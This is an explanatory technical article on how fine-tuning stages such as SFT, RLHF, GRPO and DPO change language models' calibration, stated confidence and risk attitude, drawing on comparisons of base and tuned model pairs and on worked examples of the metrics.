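# How fine-tuning on human preferences changes language models' confidence and appetite for risk

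## Confidence, risk attitude and the training stages that may change them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers build it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict very large amounts of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example answers, on people's preferences between answers and, increasingly, on automatic checks of whether an answer is right. This turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks by itself.

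Post-training may also change a model's confidence and risk attitude, though its designers did not set out to change either. Confidence here covers how much probability the model puts on its own answers, how sure it sounds, and what its internal computations indicate about whether it is right. Risk attitude is how a decision-maker trades expected gain against uncertainty, given its estimate of the odds. Both matter more when a model acts than when it only answers. A coding agent that overestimates its chances may submit a broken repair instead of asking for help. A risk-seeking agent may do the same even if it estimates its chances accurately.

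### What each training stage rewards

Pretraining directly penalizes overconfidence about the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) cite the standard result that this loss is lowest on average only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If 70% of texts continue some phrase with "Paris", a model scores best by predicting 0.7. A prediction of 0.99 loses more on the other 30% than it gains on the 70%.

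However, it does so for text, not for truth. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good text predictor has to represent it, but nobody wants an assistant to assert it half the time. Base models are also awkward to use as assistants. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied the name and then continued with loosely related web text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered in two sentences.

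Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step of post-training. It uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. People or stronger models write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them token by token. What these answers assert depends on the writer's knowledge, so imitating them can make the model more likely to answer without hedging when the base model was unsure.

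SFT could also affect confidence if it continues after the loss on held-out examples starts to worsen. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later post-training. They ran SFT for 16 passes over answers to about 13,000 prompts. The held-out loss began to worsen after the first pass, but they continued because longer training improved the ratings that people gave. Guo and colleagues had seen something similar in an image classifier, whose error rate fell from 29% to 27% while its held-out log loss, a measure of how good its probabilities were, got worse. SFT alone might do the same to a language model before any preference data enters. To attribute a change in confidence to preference training, researchers therefore need the SFT checkpoint, the copy of the model saved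 between the two stages, as well as the base model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people comparing a model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score, so that the difference between two scores equals the log odds that a labeller prefers the first answer. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. An answer's correctness affects its score only as far as labellers notice and care about it.

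In the next step of RLHF, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores each answer as a whole, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which limits how far the language model moves from the SFT model it started as. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the language model's probabilities differ from those of the SFT model.

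PPO, the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, relies on a value function, a separate network that predicts at each token how much reward the finished answer will earn. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than predicted and lowers the probability of those that led to less. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved past a set limit in one round. PPO therefore trains the value function to estimate success but rewards the language model only for the outcome.

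*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops the value function. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of four answers is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With 64 answers per question, the number in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, a lone right answer gets +7.9. Every token in an answer receives the same figure, so a hedge in a right answer becomes more likely and a boast in a wrong answer becomes less likely.

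The rewards in such a run may come from a reward model or from a checker, such as a program that compares the final number with the known solution. Practitioners call training with a checker "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A plain right-or-wrong reward does not depend on how accurate the model's confidence was.

*DeepSeekMath* reports that after GRPO, the answer the model gave most often in a batch of samples was right more often than before, but the chance that at least one sample in the batch was right did not improve. The training had mainly moved probability towards answers the model could already produce. This raises the probability of the favoured answer, which leads to overconfidence wherever accuracy does not rise to match.

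Direct preference optimization (DPO) is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF, but it needs neither a separate reward model nor answers sampled during training. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. For each answer, DPO divides its probability under the model being trained by its probability under the reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint, and takes the logarithm. Training rewards the model for making this logarithm larger for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Because only the gap between the two logarithms matters, both answers may lose probability, provided that the rejected one loses more.

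Released models usually pass through several of these stages. Lambert describes the Tülu 3 recipe as SFT on about a million examples, then training on about a million preference pairs, then a small run with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. In newer recipes, developers train specialist models in separate fields and then train one final model to match them all. Comparing a base model with its released chat version therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages, and cannot show that RLHF in particular caused a difference.

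### Four measures of self-assessment

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the answer token. A researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question with lettered options and reads off the probability of each letter, without asking the model how confident it is. The method works poorly for open-ended questions because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

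Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, proposed P(True) for such questions. The researcher samples an answer from the model, then gives the model a second prompt containing the question, the proposed answer, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the first option. Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested this on base models of up to 52 billion parameters, using trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code. Answers that the largest model rated above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to lie near 0.5 and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers.

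Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses two common forms. The model either gives a percentage or picks one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers convert to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. Stated confidence is text, so SFT and preference training act on it as they do on tone or layout.

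The fourth measure takes confidence from the model's hidden states instead of its output. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that the network computes for each token at each layer and that later layers work from. To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions without altering it, records the hidden states, and marks whether each answer was right. The researcher then fits a small classifier to predict the mark from the hidden state and tests it on new questions. If it predicts well, the hidden states carry information about correctness. That information is the model's internal estimate, whether or not it appears in the output. Probes are an attempt to overcome a limit that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022, when they wrote of their own model that "we can't infer its beliefs" because it was a black box.

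Even if a probe works, the network may not use the information it detects. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a chosen vector, often the direction the probe found, to the hidden states and checking whether the answers or the stated confidence change. The probe may also have learned how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether this particular model can answer it.

Kadavath and colleagues addressed the second doubt with another measure, P(IK), the probability that "I know", which the model estimates from the question alone, before any answer is given. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict, through an extra output, the share that was right. They then compared two models of about equal ability with different pretraining data, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. Some of the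 signal, though apparently not much, was therefore about the model itself. The researchers fine-tuned the whole network along with the extra output, so P(IK) is not a probe, though it is easy to confuse with one. Their result shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, but leaves open what its hidden states contained before fine-tuning.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. In the example that Guo and colleagues use, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

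ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states a confidence of 0.9 every time, and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one bin, and the ECE is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Here the 70 right answers contribute 0.01 each and the 30 wrong ones 0.81 each. The total is 25, which divided by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.25. The model would have scored the same by stating a confidence of 0.5 every time.

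AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model in the example gives every answer the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. Two other models with the same 70 right answers show how much the measures can diverge.

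| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 for the 70 right answers, 0.90 for the 30 wrong ones | 0.28 | 0.24 | 1.0 |

The model in the bottom row has the worst calibration of the three, but its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. A user who knew this pattern could read 0.90 as "wrong" and never be misled. The model in the middle row is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. A simple rescaling of the scores can fix poor calibration when the ranking is good, but no rescaling that keeps their order can fix poor ranking.

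*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a coding experiment that comes close to the middle row. GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model, reviewed finished software repairs and estimated the chance that each was correct. Its estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of the repairs worked. Fitting a smooth curve from the stated to the corrected probabilities reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC was 0.58, and this type of correction does not change it. The corrected estimates were therefore accurate on average but still a poor guide to which repairs would fail.

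In a short test, Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model trained to be helpful and harmless was badly overconfident, but that a simple adjustment largely corrected this on three separate evaluations. They divided the model's raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, of 2.5 before turning them into probabilities. This never changes which option ranks first, but with two options it lowers a probability of 0.95 to about 0.76. Since the same constant worked on all three evaluations, the simplest explanation is that RLHF had made the model's probabilities more extreme in general and left much of the information behind them intact. The test covered one training recipe from 2022, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could correct.

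ECE figures from different papers are seldom directly comparable. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each of ten bins. On multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues count only the model's top choice, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues count the confidence in all four options, including the three wrong ones. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which requires comparing its average confidence with its accuracy.

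### Risk attitude, and why choices alone do not reveal it

Economists describe choices under uncertainty with expected utility. A utility function u gives each outcome a value, and the worth of a gamble is the sum of those values weighted by their probabilities:

U = Σ pᵢ × u(xᵢ)

When u is a straight line, the decision-maker is risk-neutral and considers only the average payoff. When u is concave, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, so the decision-maker is risk-averse and prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. A convex u makes the decision-maker risk-seeking. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) fits such functions to the choices that language models make between lotteries.

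Suppose an agent turns down a 50% chance of 100 dollars in favour of a sure 40 dollars. A risk-neutral agent that accepted the stated odds would value the gamble at 50 dollars and take it, so the refusal could come from the agent's beliefs or from its utility function. A risk-neutral agent that put the odds at 35% would value the gamble at 35 dollars and prefer the sure 40. An agent that accepted the 50% but had square-root utility would also refuse, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × √100 = 5, while the utility of the sure sum is √40, or about 6.3. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell which explanation is correct.

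Measuring the same gamble more finely does not separate belief from utility. If the utility of nothing is zero, the agent refuses whenever its probability of winning is below u(40) ÷ u(100), and many pairs of belief and utility satisfy that condition. Even if the observer varies the sure amount and finds that the agent is indifferent at exactly 25 dollars, it could be a risk-neutral agent that puts the odds at 25% or a square-root agent that puts them at 50%. Random choice can also lead to refusals. Wang and colleagues assume that a decision-maker takes the better option only with a probability that grows with the difference in utility. If that probability rises slowly enough, a risk-neutral agent with the right odds will still turn down a good gamble fairly often.

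Separating belief from utility requires fixing or measuring one of them independently. Wang and colleagues state the odds in every lottery, which fixes the model's beliefs as far as it takes those odds at face value. Another method offers the same prize in both options, so that utility cancels out. The agent chooses between 100 dollars if its repair passes the tests and 100 dollars with a known chance k. The k at which the agent switches shows how likely it thinks the repair is to pass. A third method uses a probe to estimate the belief without having the agent make a choice.

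Confidence and risk attitude are hardest to tell apart when agents do practical work, because the prompt doesn't give the probability that, for example, a software repair will succeed. If a post-trained agent attempts tasks that its SFT checkpoint would have handed back, the training may have raised its estimate of success, or left that estimate unchanged and reduced the weight it gives to failure.

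### Where a change can sit

Post-training can shift a model's behaviour by changing any of three things. It may change the internal estimate, so that the hidden states carry worse or optimistically biased information about the chance of success. It may change the readout, the computation that turns hidden states into an answer or a stated confidence, so that an estimate once expressed as "probably" is now expressed as "certainly". Or it may change the action the agent takes given the same estimate. Changes in risk attitude are of this third kind.

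Each possibility should affect probes, confidence measures and choices differently. If the internal estimate has lost information, a new probe fitted to the post-trained model should rank right and wrong answers less well than a probe fitted to the earlier checkpoint. Reusing the old probe would not test this, because it may fail merely because training moved the information to another direction in the hidden states. If the estimate has become more optimistic but kept its order, the change is harder to detect. A new probe corrects for the optimism by learning the true success rate from its new labels, and a uniform shift does not change AUROC. If the readout has changed, the new probe should do as well as the earlier one while P(True) or the stated confidence moves away from accuracy. A change in action should appear as different choices on gambles where both the odds and the confidence measures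 are unchanged.

The three can also affect one another. When an agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, a sentence such as "this fix will work" becomes part of the input for the next step. A change that began in the readout can then affect the action, and perhaps the internal estimate, within a single task.

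## Six model pairs compared before and after post-training

The best-known early evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They use questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects and four options per question. OpenAI recorded the probability that the model gave to each option's letter, sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted the share of right answers in each bin. Confidence generally matched accuracy in the base model but matched it much less closely after post-training, even though the two versions scored about the same on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

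Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found the same pattern in Llama 2 70B, a model with public weights. The chat version's probabilities were generally worse calibrated than the base version's. Developers now seldom publish such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Outside researchers therefore depend on developers who release both the base model and the finished one.

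### Base and tuned versions on the same questions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The instruction-tuned model is the developer's release that has been through all of post-training. People normally use it through a chat template, a fixed format that marks which text came from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier comparisons had changed the weights and the format together. To separate the two, they tested both models with the same plain prompt, then tested the tuned model with its chat template. They measured confidence using the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters on MMLU.

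| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned with plain prompt | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
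| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With the plain prompt, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.13. Using the chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 0.027. Since most of the increase in ECE occurred without the template, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main cause of the miscalibration and that the chat format makes it worse.

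That conclusion fits some pairs much better than others. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 4B started with almost the same ECE, but tuning added 0.02 to the first and 0.32 to the second. Gemma 3 4B accounts for about two fifths of the total increase from tuning, and without it the average increase would be 0.09. For the two Llama models, the template raised ECE about as much as tuning did. In all three families, calibration worsened more in the smaller model, though developers may also train small and large models differently.

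The tuned Gemma 3 4B has an extreme ECE of 0.42. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering the probabilities of all four letters, but this figure is more consistent with counting only the top choice. A model that puts all its probability on one letter and is right 58% of the time would have an ECE of 0.42 on its top choice, but 0.21 averaged over all four letters. If the figure does cover only the top choice, the tuned model is almost certain of its answer on nearly every question, including the 42% it gets wrong. Comparisons within the table still hold if one formula produced every figure.

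### The same answer in the assistant's turn and the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. To test this, they wrote two prompts for each question. In one, the user asks the question, an answer such as "B" appears in the assistant's turn, and the user asks how confident the model is in that answer. In the other, the user supplies both the question and the answer, then asks the same thing. They did this for all four options, so the answer presented as the model's own was often one it would not have chosen.

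All six models were more confident when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have produced the opposite result. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 points when the model stated a percentage and 27 points when it picked a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The smallest difference was 1.5 points, for percentages from Llama 3.1 70B, and the largest was 46 points, for phrases from Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, showed differences of 8, 11 and 22 points on the same three measures.

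They suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. That inference is partly sound in ordinary use, because a model tends to give the answer it assigns the highest probability, but here the researchers had chosen the answer. Some of the effect may also come from the wording, since one prompt asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

A differently designed experiment supports the idea. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and then to choose again. The second time, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 and cut the rate at which it changed its answer from 32.5% to 13.1%. Some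 of the second-round prompts also included advice, supposedly from another model. Without such advice, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because when the researchers replaced the first answer with a wrong one in an easy task, the model changed it 74.5% of the time.

Neither experiment shows that post-training creates the bias, because base models have no assistant turn and the ownership test did not include the six base models.

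The finding does suggest a cheap repair, which is to let the model answer as usual and then show it the answer in a user's turn when asking for its confidence. The average ECE over the six pairs shows how much this helps:

| Setting | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Tuned model, plain prompt | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Tuned model, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
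| Tuned model, answer in the user's turn | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

With phrases, the repaired tuned models did better than the base models. With P(True), their ECE was still about twice as high.

These gains may overstate how much the repair would help in practice. Three of every four answers in this test are wrong by design, and the models were far too confident overall. Their confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and to between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's turn. Anything that lowers confidence across the board therefore improves both ECE and the Brier score here, even if it does nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tried maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and an open-ended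 version of MMLU, where the model judged a single answer without a list of options. Putting the answer in the user's turn also reduced ECE on these tasks, by an average of 0.06 to 0.18 depending on the task and method, compared with 0.10 to 0.26 on the multiple-choice version.

### Stated confidence against token probabilities

The gap between base and tuned models remained when the models were explicitly asked for their confidence. With the plain prompt, tuning raised the average ECE by 0.18 for P(True), 0.16 for percentages and 0.11 for phrases. The chat template had a less consistent effect. With P(True), it lowered the ECE of three of the six tuned models.

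This appears to conflict with Tian and colleagues, who found that models trained with RLHF often state better-calibrated confidence than their probabilities imply. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2 70B Chat on short factual questions. Most of these models did not expose their token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as an estimate. They compared this with a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right in one reply. On trivia questions, using stated confidence instead of sampling reduced ECE from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4 and from 0.140 to 0.068 for ChatGPT. On science questions, the single-guess prompt reduced ChatGPT's ECE only from 0.256 to 0.234, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.065.

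The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence in the same tuned model, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each measure before and after tuning. A tuned model's stated confidence can be better than its token probabilities and still worse than the stated confidence of its base model.

The studies also differ in which answers they score. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer the model chose, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the model rate all four options. If a model assigned 85% confidence to every answer and chose correctly 80% of the time, its ECE would be 0.05 on its chosen answers but 0.60 across all four options, because only a quarter of the options are correct.

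Stated confidence lost most of its advantage over sampling when Tian and colleagues had ChatGPT give its answer first and its probability in a second turn, much like the assistant's-turn prompt in the ownership test. ECE was 0.131 on trivia, barely below the 0.140 from sampling, and 0.340 on science questions, well above the 0.256 from sampling. Ownership bias would produce this pattern, but Tian and colleagues did not test for it.

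When researchers score only the models' own answers, more recent models behave much as Tian and colleagues described. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 on five question sets. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probabilities in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and question set.

A lower ECE did not always mean more useful confidence. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence cut ECE from 0.151 to 0.071 for Llama 2 70B Chat on trivia. They also scored how much accuracy improves as the model drops the answers it is least sure of, with higher scores being better. That score fell from 0.865 to 0.793, so stated confidence was closer to actual accuracy on average but less useful for picking out which answers to trust.

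### Bundled stages and hidden states

The models in each released pair are separated by SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning together, so comparing the six pairs cannot show which stage raised the ECE.

Checkpoints saved between stages give a better indication of each stage's effect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports that one version of Mistral 7B was still fairly well calibrated after SFT but significantly miscalibrated after DPO. Tan and colleagues tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on trivia. Its token probabilities became less well calibrated, with ECE rising from 0.163 after SFT to 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its stated confidence became better calibrated over the same stages, with ECE falling from 0.300 to 0.227 to 0.205. Tan and colleagues think stated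 confidence depends heavily on how well a model follows instructions, which could explain the improvement.

Letter probabilities, P(True) and stated confidence are all outputs too, so the large increase for Gemma 3 4B could mean that tuning damaged the model's internal estimate of whether it is right, or only that the readout now turns every estimate into near-certainty. Kumaran and colleagues' results for the tuned Gemma 3 12B are more consistent with a faulty readout, at least on their task. The model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.88), and its ECE was 0.09 after they divided its raw scores by a temperature of 3.3.

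Tan and colleagues fitted a linear map from the tuned model's final-layer hidden states to those of its base model on the same text, then applied the base model's output layer to the result. Fitting the map did not require knowing which answers were right. For the finished OLMo 2 7B on trivia, this reduced ECE from 0.212 to 0.031, and they conclude that post-training had not entirely erased the calibration information. However, a single temperature fitted to labelled answers did about as well on those questions, with a Brier score of 0.194 against 0.197 for the map. On MMLU the map did clearly better, at 0.177 against 0.228, which suggests that the hidden states there may contain calibration information that a simple rescaling of the output can't recover.

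## One model trained on the same data by SFT, GRPO and DPO

Training copies of one model on the same data with different methods separates the methods' effects more directly than comparing released models does. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, training one copy each with SFT, GRPO and DPO. They theorized that SFT produces well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and DPO produce overconfidence.

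### Matching frequencies and maximising reward

The theory is based on what each method optimises. Cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining and SFT, favours probabilities that match the frequencies in the data, but reward training does not.

Suppose the model cannot tell apart the questions in some group, and A is the right answer to 60% of them and B to the other 40%. It has to give A the same probability p on all of them. The average cross-entropy loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each right answer, the average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1. At that point the model always answers A with complete certainty, although A is right only 60% of the time.

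This overconfidence comes from the right-or-wrong reward, and other rewards avoid it. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) describes earlier work that rewarded models with proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, which give the best average score when the stated probability is the true one. But a model can also score well under such a rule by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

### The optimum that RLHF and DPO share

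In RLHF, the KL penalty limits how far the model can move towards p = 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure to concentrate probability, and that the penalty only opposes it. The balance between them depends on β, the penalty's weight.

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model, and r(y) the reward. Training maximises

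Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard way to handle such a constraint. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

r(y) − β (log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Both β and λ are the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) therefore gives

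π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this optimum is unique, by rewriting the objective as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*. That divergence is zero only when the two are equal.

DPO solves the same formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The Z terms cancel when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt. DPO puts this difference into the formula that turns reward gaps into preference probabilities, then fits the model directly to the recorded preferences.

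To see how the formula affects confidence, suppose two answers have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores the first higher by 1, which corresponds to 73% of labellers preferring it.

| β | Factor by which the odds grow | Probability of the first answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.99997 |

Only β differs between the rows. The labellers' preference is the same in each, and the model has learned nothing new about which answer is right. If the reward model had favoured the second answer by the same margin, the model at β = 0.1 would have given that answer a probability of 0.99993.

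DPO can do the same with mixed preferences. If 60% of the training pairs prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A, the best-fitting reward gap is log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), about 0.41. With β at 0.05, the value Xie and colleagues used, a model that started by giving A and B equal probability would end up giving A 99.97%.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that maximises reward without a penalty always gives the first. With the KL penalty, the model reproduces the labellers' split only if β is 1 and the reference model gave both answers equal probability, so the bias remains even with a perfect reward model. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B, the probabilities were rarely balanced, and one answer often had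 nearly all the probability. They suggest that differences in length may be the cause.

Whether such a shift can be undone depends on what the reward tracks. If it tracks the reference model's own log probabilities, the optimum is the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which concentrates probability on answers that were already likely. A single temperature can reverse this sharpening, as one largely did for the RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues tested. Pure sharpening should therefore raise ECE but leave AUROC nearly unchanged. A reward that depends on tone, length or confident wording shifts different answers by different amounts, and no single temperature can reverse that.

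The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real runs may not reach. With a right-or-wrong reward, all the right answers keep their relative proportions at that end point. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network often cannot represent this ideal distribution, and that a small β then pushes the network towards a few valid outputs.

### Results on seven tasks

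Xie and colleagues used 5,000 training examples for each of seven tasks and trained every copy of the model for 1,600 steps. Four tasks required the model to choose a label: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), AG News (news topics), CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag (sentence completion). For these tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels.

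The other three were GSM8K (school maths problems), TriviaQA with retrieved documents, and TriviaQA without them. For these, the model wrote an answer and then replied to "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No". Confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", a version of P(True).

The training data for all three methods included such self-evaluation questions, with a mix of right and wrong answers to judge. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a right answer or a right self-evaluation and 0 otherwise, and its KL weight was only 0.001. DPO paired each right label with a randomly chosen wrong one. For written answers to GSM8K and TriviaQA, it used an empty string as the rejected answer.

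| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT gave the best result on all three measures. It raised AUROC on every task, so it made confidence better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, as well as correcting its scale. On CommonsenseQA after SFT, the least confident tenth of answers had an average confidence of 0.46 and an accuracy of 46%. The next tenth had an average confidence of 0.61 and an accuracy of 61%. After GRPO, the least confident tenth had an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 48%, and average confidence in every other tenth rounded to 1.000.

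Xie and colleagues also tested a practical use of confidence, letting each model look up documents for a TriviaQA question only when its confidence fell below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions for which the original model looked up documents rose only from 25% to 31%, because few of its confidence values lay between those thresholds. The SFT model's share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model looked up documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain available from looking them up for every question.

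### Repair rather than damage

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degrade the reliability of confidence, but their table only weakly supports this. Both methods lowered ECE on all seven tasks. GRPO barely changed average AUROC. DPO lowered it, but nearly all of the drop came from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Across the other six tasks, the average was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after. The GSM8K figure also depends on few errors, since the DPO model got only about 6% of the problems wrong. The empty strings probably don't fully explain the GSM8K drop, because DPO also used them for TriviaQA, where AUROC rose.

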